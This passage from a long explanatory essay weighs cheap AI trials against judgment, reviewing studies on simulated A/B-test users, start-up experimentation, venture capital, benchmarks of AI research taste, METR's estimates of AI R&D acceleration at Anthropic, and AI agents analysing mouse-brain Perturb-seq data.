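The method depends on a strong assumption, stated in the 2019 version of the paper, that the long-term outcome does not depend on the treatment once the short-term outcomes are known. This means the treatment can affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term outcomes the researcher measured. If job training helps people only by getting them into work within eighteen months, the index will be right. If it also gives them a certificate that employers start to value in the fifth year, the index will miss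 that benefit. An index based only on this week's ad clicks would miss ads blindness in the same way.

The old relationship must also still hold for the people in the new experiment. Both conditions are easier to meet for a change that resembles past ones, because there is a record of how those turned out. Like the pump engineer's memory, a surrogate index relies on slow trials that somebody has already run, so it is least reliable for a new kind of product.

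### Simulated users

If the number of visitors limits A/B testing, the obvious way to use AI is to simulate them. Researchers give a language model a description of a customer, show it two versions of a page, and ask which one that customer would prefer. They repeat this for hundreds or thousands of customers and add up the answers.

In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026), a team at Amazon built 935 simulated customers from anonymised records of real shopping and compared their choices with the results of 40 past A/B tests. The simulation matched the direction of the real result in 75% of the tests that measured clicks and 80% of those that measured subscriptions. An earlier system that used invented customers did so in 67% of a different set of 47 tests.

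These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. The team started with more than 90 tests and dropped those without a clear real-world result, which would have been the hardest to predict. With only 20 tests of each kind, the margin of error is about 20 points either way. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. It was 40–45%, no better than chance, when each simulated customer saw one version at a time. It reached 75–80% on both kinds of test only when customers saw both versions together and rated each from 1 to 10.

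In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) ran a stricter check, also at Amazon. They simulated 67 past marketing tests with 1,000 AI agents per test, each modelled on a real customer who had taken part. The agents predicted the direction of the effect correctly 70% of the time. But many of the real effects were so small that repeating the same experiment would give the same direction only 69% of the time. Always predicting that the new version is better would have been right 57% of the time, and the agents tended to predict this. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence that the agents can predict test results. The tests were too noisy to show whether they can.

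The simulation was clearly worse as a guide to decisions. It matched the real test's verdict (launch, reject or inconclusive) in only 41% of cases, against 33% by chance, largely because the agents reacted far too strongly. Hut and Masoero corrected for this by first simulating a period before the test, for which they knew what the real customers had done. On the 16 tests where they tried it, the correction cut the squared error about 77-fold. This corrects the size of the predicted effects, but a company choosing between two pages mainly needs to know which one does better.

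Agents can also underreact. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), Joel Persson of Spotify simulated headline tests from the website Upworthy. The raw model outputs recovered only 39% of the effect on real readers, and calibrating them against human data closed the gap. Since the error can go either way, each setting needs its own correction, which requires real tests.

A simulated experiment can also lose the main benefit of random assignment. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) finds that a model can portray two simulated users with the same initial description as different people, depending on which version they see. A model that reads an advertisement for an expensive watch might start to play a richer customer. The experiment then compares two kinds of customer as well as two advertisements. Describing the simulated users in more detail at the start reduces the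 problem.

A rough simulation could still help a company choose what to test. Suppose 10% of its ideas are good and a simulator classifies good and bad ideas correctly 75% of the time. Of 1,000 ideas, the simulator passes 75 of the 100 good ones and 225 of the 900 bad ones. The company then runs 300 live tests instead of 1,000, and a quarter of the ideas it tests are good. The company loses 25 good ideas, which matters little if they are all worth about the same. But if 2% of ideas provide most of the value, as at Bing, one of the 25 could be worth more than all the traffic saved. The simulator would be safest if it mostly misclassified ideas with small effects, and nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

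### Start-ups that test

The evidence so far is about single pages and features. Whether testing helps a whole company is harder to study, because researchers can't easily assign companies to test or not. Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2022), in *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, used the fact that start-ups adopted A/B testing software at different times. According to *Scientific approach to testing ideas helps startups fail and scale faster* (2021), they tracked the growth, products and technology use of more than 35,000 high-technology start-ups founded between 2008 and 2013.

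*Experimentation and Start-up Performance* reports that relatively few start-ups adopted A/B testing, but those that did improved their performance by at least 30%. They had more page views and introduced more new features. Testing also made extreme results more common. In the 2019 version of the paper, Koning and colleagues found that younger companies that tested failed sooner, while older ones were more likely to grow large. Failing sooner is often a benefit, since founders and investors can move on.

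A gain of 30% is hard to explain by small improvements to web pages, since Airbnb's 250 tests added 6%. Young products may have more room to improve than mature ones, or start-ups may use tests to choose between whole products as well as buttons. Companies may also adopt testing when they are already about to grow, for example after hiring a good product manager. Comparing each company with its own past removes fixed differences between companies, but it can't fully rule out this explanation. The 30% is therefore probably an upper estimate of the effect of testing itself.

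Companies with experienced managers gained more from testing. This supports the view that judgment makes trials more valuable, though experienced managers may instead be better at getting a company to act on the results.

Small companies may be slow to adopt testing because they lack users. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer advise that a company needs at least thousands of active users, and preferably tens of thousands, before A/B tests are useful. A start-up has to make its first decisions about what to build and for whom before it has that many users.

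### Cheap computing and smaller bets

The nearest historical parallel to cheap AI labour may be the arrival of cloud computing in the 2000s. Until then, a web start-up had to buy servers to find out whether anyone wanted its product. Cloud computing let it rent computing by the hour, which made a first attempt at a company much cheaper in some industries and hardly any cheaper in others. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) uses this difference as a natural experiment on venture capitalists.

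In industries where cloud computing made it cheaper to start a company, investors put less money into each company's first round and backed more companies, a strategy known as "spray and pray". *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (2017), a summary of the research, reports that these investors were less likely to take a seat on a company's board, and so did less to guide it. They were also less likely to invest in it again, and more of the companies failed.

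Making many small investments can be a good strategy even if a higher share of the companies fail. If one start-up in fifty becomes a huge success, an investor who backs ten has an 18% chance of holding at least one such company, while an investor who backs forty has a 55% chance but will also own many more failures. The strategy pays if the first small investment reveals which companies deserve more money, and Ewens and colleagues conclude that investors did learn a lot about a company's potential from these early experiments. This information matters most for the best outcomes, because it lets investors put their later money into the few companies that might become very valuable. It is less clear how much those companies lost by having less guidance.

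The change in which ideas got funded is more troubling for the case for search. Ewens and colleagues found that innovation shifted towards ideas whose prospects investors could learn quickly and cheaply, and away from complex technologies, where a first experiment costs more and reveals less. The share of innovation in complex technologies fell, though the total amount may not have. But investors did not use the savings from cheap trials to run more of the expensive ones.

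Cheap AI trials could have a similar effect on a larger scale. If AI cuts the cost of testing a phone app a hundredfold and the cost of testing a new kind of battery by half, the app becomes a much more attractive investment, even if the battery would be worth more to the world. People would then see search succeed repeatedly, partly because they had moved their money to the problems where it works. Anyone backing the battery would have to rely on judgment and would have less evidence to show other investors than the app's makers would.

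The parallel is weaker for oversight. Cloud computing made servers cheaper but gave investors no more time, so each company got less of their attention. AI labour may also be able to do some of the overseeing, such as reading every company's accounts each week and flagging problems early. How well it would do this depends on whether AI has any judgment of its own.

Cheaper trials could also make companies less likely to all choose the same approach. *The Case for Betting on Long Shots*, from Duke University's business school, describes research by Ashish Arora, Sharique Hasan and William Miles, who found that when each company can afford only one experiment, companies tend to choose the same safe approach and may all fail together. A company that can afford fifty experiments can try the safe approach and many unlikely ones. That benefit would shrink if every company took its ideas from the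 same two or three AI models.

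## AI research: whether models now supply the judgment

People who argue for search assume that AI offers plenty of labour but little judgment. That seemed a fair description in April 2026, when Ryan Greenblatt called AIs' taste "quite bad" in many domains and thought it was improving slowly. If models now have good taste, a company can get both trials and judgment from the same AI, and it matters much less which it relies on. Researchers published two tests of models' taste in the autumn of 2026. The best model did better than human experts on one, but no model scored above 60% on the other.

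### Experiments on a fixed problem

For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) wrote eight research problems of the kind AI companies work on, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. They keep the problems secret so that models can't find the answers online. In an example they published but did not use, the researcher gets about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, picks 500 million of them, and trains a small language model on the selection. The score is how well that model predicts clean text in all nine languages.

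The test separates taste from coding skill by splitting the work between two roles. The Researcher, the model or person being tested, describes each experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single GPU (the kind of processor used to train AI models) and reports the results. The Coder is not told whether a person or a model sent the request. The Researcher sees a validation score for each attempt, but the final score comes from test data the Researcher never sees. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

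Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid each one to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. The experts used the same Coder and budgets, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best expert attempt at each problem became the baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score of the worse run and find when the better run first reached it. If an expert uses all 40 GPU hours and a model reaches the expert's final score after 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

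| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

A multiplier of 2.3 is like reaching the best expert's final score after about 17 of the 40 hours. Opus 5.5 was the best of the 20 models tested. The interval is wide because multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between problems, and Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused to attempt one of the eight. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's figure.

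The comparison is harder on the models than it looks, because a model's figure averages six runs per problem while the baseline keeps only the best of about three experts. But the experts worked without AI and might have done better with it, and researchers at AI companies do use it.

The multiplier doubled every 14 months from GPT-4 in 2023 until December 2025, and has doubled every three months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0). But the quality of the models' final results, compared with the experts', has doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of speeding up.

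Both trends can be true because the last improvements to a result are the slowest. Suppose an expert takes 10 hours to get 95% of the way to the final score and 30 more to finish. A model that finishes at 95% has a multiplier of 0.25, and one that matches the expert has a multiplier of 1, so a result about 5% better quadruples the multiplier. The three-month doubling is therefore a fair measure of how much computing good taste saves, but it overstates how much the results improved.

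An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, including the GPU, and an average expert run cost $9,123, most of it salary. For the price of one expert run, a company could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best result. Jaffe and Sherburn think that spending as much on the agents as on the experts could improve the agents' results significantly, though they did not try it. The 32 runs would also use 32 times as much computing as one run, and sceptics of AI-driven research say the companies are short of computing.

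### Noise, novelty and missing scores

The experts were better than Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. METR's agents had a similar problem on the NanoGPT speedrun, where some of their apparent gains vanished on a second run. Fable 5.1 also bundled several training runs into one experiment and rarely dropped an idea halfway through, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

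Few of the winning ideas were new. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI sort 540 of the models' chosen submissions into four classes:

- tuned, which follows a known recipe and adjusts its settings
- composed, which combines published methods
- modified, which changes the structure of a published method
- invented, which has a part that does not exist in the literature

No submission counted as invented, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. Better runs had more composed and modified submissions, while most of the weak ones were tuned. The human experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, with none invented, so these results don't show that models are less inventive than people. Forty hours on one GPU may be too little for invention to be worthwhile, in which case the benchmark doesn't test for it.

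Removing the score reduced performance more. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn told the Researcher that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and gave it no validation data. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts also did not work under these conditions, so the models may compare better with people than the lower figures suggest. Still, a loss of about half is what one would expect if deciding what to measure takes judgment.

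Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets it guessed would resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, but scores on that data often predicted the real score badly. Choosing a good proxy is part of taste, and Opus 5.0 seems to have been better at it.

The multiplier covers only experiments that run one after another. A multiplier of two means reaching a score in half the time on the same GPU. A company can't get the same benefit by doubling its GPUs, because extra GPUs allow more experiments per round but no extra rounds. In the earlier example of the faulty program, ten tests in a row achieved as much as 1,023 run at once. Jaffe and Sherburn think the models' multiplier for parallel computing is probably growing faster than the one they measured, but they have no data on it.

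Jaffe and Sherburn also tested foresight by asking models to predict an experiment's score before seeing it. The 1,173 experiments came from earlier runs, and for each one the model saw what that run had already tried and how it had scored. They divided each prediction's error by the typical change from one score to the next. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because repeating the same training gives slightly different results. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by about October 2030.

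An AI that predicts an experiment's result well doesn't need to run it, so better prediction reduces the need for trials. This is the reverse of using trials to replace judgment. Prediction is improving fairly slowly, with error falling by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo.

### Choosing before the evidence arrives

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) introduces TASTE-BENCH, a benchmark in which the model cannot experiment. It consists of 502 decision forks, which are points in a long task where an agent had two options and the record shows which worked better. The model sees the task and everything the agent did up to the fork, then picks one of the two options.

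In one of the forks, someone has altered a language model's embedding table, the numbers that represent each word, and its prediction error has risen from about 2.55 to 10.5. The agent has just noticed that the numbers in the table are too small. It can retrain the table on ordinary text or try multiplying the whole table by a range of factors. Rescaling follows naturally from what the agent has noticed, but it reduced the error only to 10.1, while retraining reduced it to 7.4.

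Pan and colleagues found the forks without expert labels. They collected 3,809 finished runs, 2,677 on software tasks and 1,132 on AI research tasks. Some forks are the points where a better and a worse attempt at the same task diverged. The rest are detours, in which a single agent took one approach, hit a failure, and finished the task with another.

An AI proposed 4,657 forks, and 10.8% survived the checks. A fork was kept only if four other models, as a group, could not guess the answer from the wording of the two options alone, and all four agreed with the answer after reading the whole record. Two people then reviewed a sample of 100. When they saw the outcomes and had a clear preference, they agreed with the recorded answer 170 times out of 172.

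Models often prefer whichever option comes first, so each question appears twice with the order reversed, and an answer counts only if it is right both times. Random guessing therefore scores 25%. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%, which is what a model would get if it knew the answer to 46% of the questions and guessed on the others. GPT-5.5 scored 59.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the questions, so its 0.2-point lead doesn't mean much.

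In the most relevant result, the 14 models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible at the fork, but only 21.0%, no better than guessing, when settling the question took a completed check or a good deal of further work. These averages include both strong and weak models, so the best ones may do better than 21.0% on the hardest forks.

More reasoning didn't help. Pan and colleagues ran two models at three levels of reasoning effort, and going from the lowest to the highest changed one model's score by −0.2 points and the other's by +2.2. The models reasoned most on the forks where they were least accurate, which suggests that they could tell which forks were hard but lacked the information to choose correctly.

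These scores understate how often models choose well in ordinary work. About two-thirds of the questions are detours, in each of which an agent picked the wrong option, and the checks removed forks whose answer was obvious from the wording. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, got 42.7% of the software questions right on average over the two orders. That is worse than guessing at random, as you would expect if the wrong option often looks better.

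The right choice at some of the hardest forks may also have been impossible to predict. Each option has only one or a few recorded outcomes, and an approach that is usually better can fail once. The checks catch some of these cases, but if luck decided a fork, even a perfect judge could get it wrong.

### Why the two results differ

The two benchmarks conflict less than their headline results suggest. A Researcher in TasteVal who picks a poor experiment loses a few GPU hours, sees a low score and tries something else, so quick trials can correct a bad choice. A model on TASTE-BENCH gets one choice and no feedback, so its judgment has to be right the first time. In both, models do worse when evidence is harder to get. In TasteVal, for example, removing the score roughly halved the multiplier.

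They also measure models differently. Opus 5.5 is better than experts on problems that experts find hard, while TASTE-BENCH's headline figure compares models with guessing, on questions chosen because agents had gone wrong. A model could beat most researchers and still score 60% on such questions. Pan and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5, the only model clearly above TasteVal's expert baseline.

The real disagreement is about reasoning effort. Across four settings in TasteVal, Opus 5.0 did better the more text it generated while thinking. In the highest setting, Jaffe and Sherburn stopped the model from sitting idle while an experiment ran, which made it 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary maximum setting but cost 53% more. The interval for that estimate, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain, so the evidence for the disagreement is mostly the improvement from low effort to high.

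The difference probably comes from the evidence available to the model. In TasteVal, it could study finished experiments, search the literature more widely, write down numerical predictions and decide beforehand when to abandon a run. None of these steps can reveal the outcome of a fork when the evidence doesn't exist yet. If this is right, extra thinking makes better use of trials but doesn't replace them. A direct test would give the same model both kinds of problem, which neither group did.

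### More attempts at the same problem

If models have some taste but use it unreliably, running them several times might be enough. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models three attempts each at 36 long tasks, such as improving a model or speeding up a program. They scored each result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the agent's starting program and an expert's solution.

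The gap in score between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 on the average attempt and 0.122 on the best of three, so extra attempts closed about half of it. Weaker models could often find a good solution but did so less consistently. They can also be better value. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest best-of-three score, 0.790, at about $90 per attempt, while GPT-5.5 reached 0.772 at under $17.

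Extra attempts did not close the gap on CUDA tasks, which involve low-level GPU programming. The gap was 0.403 on the average attempt and 0.414 on the best of three. These tasks also had the lowest scores on a measure of how early and how far a run found productive directions. The weaker models' code usually ran, but they didn't find the right optimisation in one attempt or in three. There were only four such tasks, so this is suggestive at most.

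TasteVal contains a similar hint. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 both design and run the experiments, it made about three times as many training runs in the same 40 GPU hours as when it worked through the Coder, and its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84. It also scored its work about half as often and was slightly more likely to pursue chance improvements in the validation score.

New methods were rare here too. Li and colleagues took each model's best attempt at each task and judged three of the 252 to be novel. This suggests that repeated attempts help little unless the model sometimes has the right idea. Iyengar found the same pattern in mathematics, where a small model's failures were concentrated on problems it could almost never solve.

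### Discarded attempts as training data

Search normally discards all but the best attempt. The forks in TASTE-BENCH come from comparing successful attempts with failed ones, so the discarded attempts are useful, and Pan and colleagues tried training a model on them.

They used the 390 software forks to train a single model, Qwen3.6-27B, in two roles. As teacher, the model was told which option had worked and wrote out the reasoning that led to it. As student, it saw only what it would see in a test and was trained to produce the teacher's reasoning. Training on the answers alone would have been simpler, but a model with so few examples tends to memorise them. On forks from tasks it had never seen, the student scored 47.9%, up from 30.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, scored 56.9% on the same questions.

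They then tested whether better choices lead to finished work. For each of 41 held-out software tasks, the student read the forks from earlier attempts and wrote notes on which direction to take and which to avoid. Another copy of the original model, given those notes, then attempted the task.

| Advice | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 14.6% |
| From the trained student | 33.7% |
| Correct at every fork | 39.0% |

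The student's advice achieved nearly four-fifths of the gain that perfect advice would have brought. But the notes came from forks found in earlier runs at the same tasks, so they pointed the agent to the important decisions and narrowed each one to two options, one of which had worked. Some of the gain must come from that, but the experiment did not test notes from an untrained model or a coin toss, which would have shown how much. The software tasks also came from only 11 code repositories, so the student may have learned the habits of particular projects along with better general judgment.

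The best-known example of search that trains judgment is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind described in 2017. A neural network suggests moves from a board position and estimates who will win. A search uses those suggestions to play out many continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The program played against itself, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game. The improved network then guided the next round of search. Training started from random play and used no human games.

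After 40 days of this, DeepMind rated the program at 5,185 on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results against one another. Without search, the network rated 3,055. That was close to the 3,144 of the version that had beaten the European champion in 2015, which used a great deal of search and had taken two years of work by people and machines. But search still added over 2,000 points to the new program's rating, enough to win practically every game against the network alone, so the network's excellent play did not make trials unnecessary.

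Donald Campbell thought foresight was a shortcut built by earlier blind search. Cheap AI labour could build such shortcuts deliberately. A company that makes ten attempts at every task can use the best result now and the other nine to help train a model that will need fewer attempts next time.

The yield is low at present. Pan and colleagues got 502 usable forks from 3,809 runs, or about one in eight. AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games that each ended quickly with a definite winner, but most work offers neither that many trials nor such definite results.

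The loop also depends on knowing which attempt was better. Finding that out takes minutes for software and ten years for the pump company's ten designs. So search trains judgment fastest where search already works well, and helps least where foresight matters most. Whether judgment learned on quick tasks carries over to slow ones is close to Cotra's question of whether short-range skill transfers. Pan and colleagues trained and tested their student on the same kind of work, so their result is not evidence either way.

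Experience can also mislead agents. Li and colleagues gave agents notes from their own earlier attempts instead of retraining them. Notes from the same task usually improved the next solution, but they sometimes passed on a wrong conclusion or kept the agent on a mediocre approach. Notes from other tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017.

### The pace of research as a whole

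Benchmarks of taste measure only one ability, but a company cares about how quickly its research moves. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues covers more kinds of work. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than its earlier ones, and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, as they were on METR's original chart, where the length of task that models could complete doubled every four months.

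Some of the open-ended tasks called for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring, which TasteVal's experimenters mostly did not have to do. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's time horizons also depend on how long each task takes a person, which METR treats as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redoes the analysis without that assumption, and the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 10-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

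Newer models also save researchers time. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot used only one task, and results were judged by how fast the program ran, so this is again work where trials are easy to judge.

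The broadest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or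 because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

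The pace of research can double while senior researchers still make the important decisions and take as long as ever over them, provided those decisions took less than half of the time to begin with. Anthropic's figure therefore can't show that Claude has good taste. METR's finding that it saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration would be stronger evidence, because a shortage of judgment would be such a bottleneck. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether METR looked for one in research decisions. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

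Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, as if it applied to research at the leading companies, and took the other assumptions from one forecaster. In the model, the probability that improvements in taste alone would make AI progress self-reinforcing rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

That calculation assumes that the unmeasured parts of taste are improving as fast as the measured part. The largest unmeasured part is choosing which problems to work on, since TasteVal assigns the Researcher its problems. The nearest existing test, from Anthropic, compares models' opinions of research proposals with those of experts. Testing the choice of problems against results would mean waiting to see which lines of research succeeded.

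## Laboratory science: whether physical trials are speeding up

An AI improving a program can run its next experiment seconds after thinking of it. In a chemistry or biology laboratory, somebody has to mix powders or breed mice, and then wait. If these slow trials limit the pace of research, cheap AI labour should produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them, and a backlog should form. There is now some evidence of a backlog, but it is harder to tell whether the tests themselves have become faster.

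### A growing list of untested ideas

The broadest evidence comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It combines a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK.

Nearly half of the scientists said they used AI every day. On average, they estimated that it saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments.

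Checking the AI's output takes up some of the time it saves. Among those who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A mathematician may check by reading a proof, but in the life sciences checking often means running an experiment, so checking the AI and waiting for the laboratory can be the same delay.

A survey like this is a reasonable way to learn whether scientists have more ideas than they can test, since they know what ideas they have waiting. It is less reliable for the hours saved, which people have to estimate from memory. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The survey also had no comparison group, so some backlogs might have grown without AI.

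A laboratory's backlog of untested ideas can grow even while testing speeds up. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a year and tests eight, so its backlog grows by two a year. If AI raises the ideas to 20 and the tests to 12, testing is 50% faster, but the backlog grows by eight a year.

The value of the queue depends on the quality of the hypotheses in it. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not examine this, though he suspected that many were worth considering. Nearly half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. Cheap cloud computing had a similar effect on venture capital, drawing money towards ideas that investors could test quickly.

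Usage records don't depend on scientists' memories. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages, which is consistent with AI speeding up the desk work around an experiment. In the accompanying survey, 98% of the 250 respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They were imagining a discovery that would otherwise take ten years. Their answers are a forecast, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out.

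### What took 32 minutes

In October 2026 OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research described a system that analysed results from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes (OpenAI, *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*).

In *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* (2026), Wigdor, Rohani and colleagues disrupted 1,947 disease-associated genes and measured how more than 7.7 million cells responded. Perturb-seq combines CRISPR, which disables chosen genes, with a reading of which genes are active in each cell. The cells came from the brains of 74 mice, according to BioWorld's *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data* (2026). That is about 26 genes per mouse and about 4,000 cells per gene.

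Those ratios are a real gain in physical trials. Disabling one gene per animal would take thousands of mice, whereas this method disrupts many genes in one brain, each in different cells. But the gain came from the laboratory method, before the AI agents started work.

Each of the 1,946 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind model, then took one disrupted gene, studied how the cells had changed, searched the scientific literature and proposed an explanation (Antipov, 2026, *Тысячи ИИ-агентов OpenAI за 32 минуты перелопатили данные миллионов клеток мозга*). A program merged their reports into a map on which researchers can compare genes, cell responses and possible mechanisms.

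One lead concerned Tsc1 and Tsc2, two genes that help control cell growth. Disrupting either had similar effects in several groups of neurons. But in the cerebellum, losing Tsc2 changed the activity of dozens of genes involved in signalling between nerve cells, while losing Tsc1 had no comparably strong effect. People with TSC2 mutations have cerebellar problems more often than people with TSC1 mutations, so the difference suggests which cells to study next.

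Another lead started from Dctn1, a gene that helps move material inside neurons. Mutations in it can cause a rare disease that resembles Parkinson's. When the gene was disabled, cells increased the activity of genes for making cholesterol. The system proposed that neurons may make more cholesterol when they can't distribute it properly.

Nobody has yet confirmed either idea in a laboratory. For Dctn1, the researchers suggest checking whether cholesterol is distributed differently in the affected neurons and whether restoring it protects them.

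The evidence on which reports are good is biologists' opinions. Biologists rated a sample of the reports for novelty, supporting evidence, priority for follow-up and confidence, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026). They also compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written each. In 60 judgments, they preferred the many-agent version 45 times and the single-agent version 10 times, with five ties, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026). In the largest workload, the many-agent version cited over 700 sources and the single-agent version cited 11, so the biologists may have preferred the report that drew on more sources, and their preference doesn't establish that its explanations were correct.

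The researchers estimate that one person would need months to a year to do the same reading, though they did not time anyone. If the reading and the experiment would each have taken six months, the agents cut the time from starting the experiment to having a list of leads by about half, since the experiment takes as long as before.

The time to a confirmed result falls by less. If one gene in twenty deserves a three-month follow-up experiment, that makes about 97 experiments, which would take nearly five years in a laboratory that can run five at a time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026) states that the model read the measurements only after the experiments were over.

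Searching old data is still useful, because laboratories produce far more of it than anyone reads. Scientific Computing World's *Stanford deploys 37,000 AI agents to create a virtual biotech* describes a similar system, built by a Stanford team, that can analyse the records of tens of thousands of clinical trials. Such a search gets more out of trials that have already been run, but it can't find an effect that no trial measured.

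### Why biology is not like mathematics

Marinka Zitnik, who works on AI for medicine at Harvard, argues in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) that each test in biomedicine is slow, costly and only partly informative. She contrasts this with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate almost for free, often as soon as a model writes it. Methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have therefore improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Several AI systems have produced biomedical findings that laboratories later confirmed, but Zitnik and her co-authors describe the full loop from hypothesis to experiment and back as still often anecdotal.

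The third problem, that tests are only partly informative, is easy to underrate. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true and an experiment gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the hypothesis is true or false. After one positive result, the hypothesis has only a 31% chance of being true. It takes four positive results in a row to pass 95%, whereas a proof checker can verify a proof in one pass.

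If each experiment takes six weeks, four in sequence take about half a year. A laboratory could run all four at once, but that uses four times the material on every hypothesis, including the nine in ten that are false. Repeats also do not help when the test itself is misleading, for example because the cell line is unsuitable.

So cheap labour alone won't make trial and search work in biology as it does in mathematics. That would require making experiments faster, needing fewer of them, or predicting their results.

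### A laboratory that runs overnight

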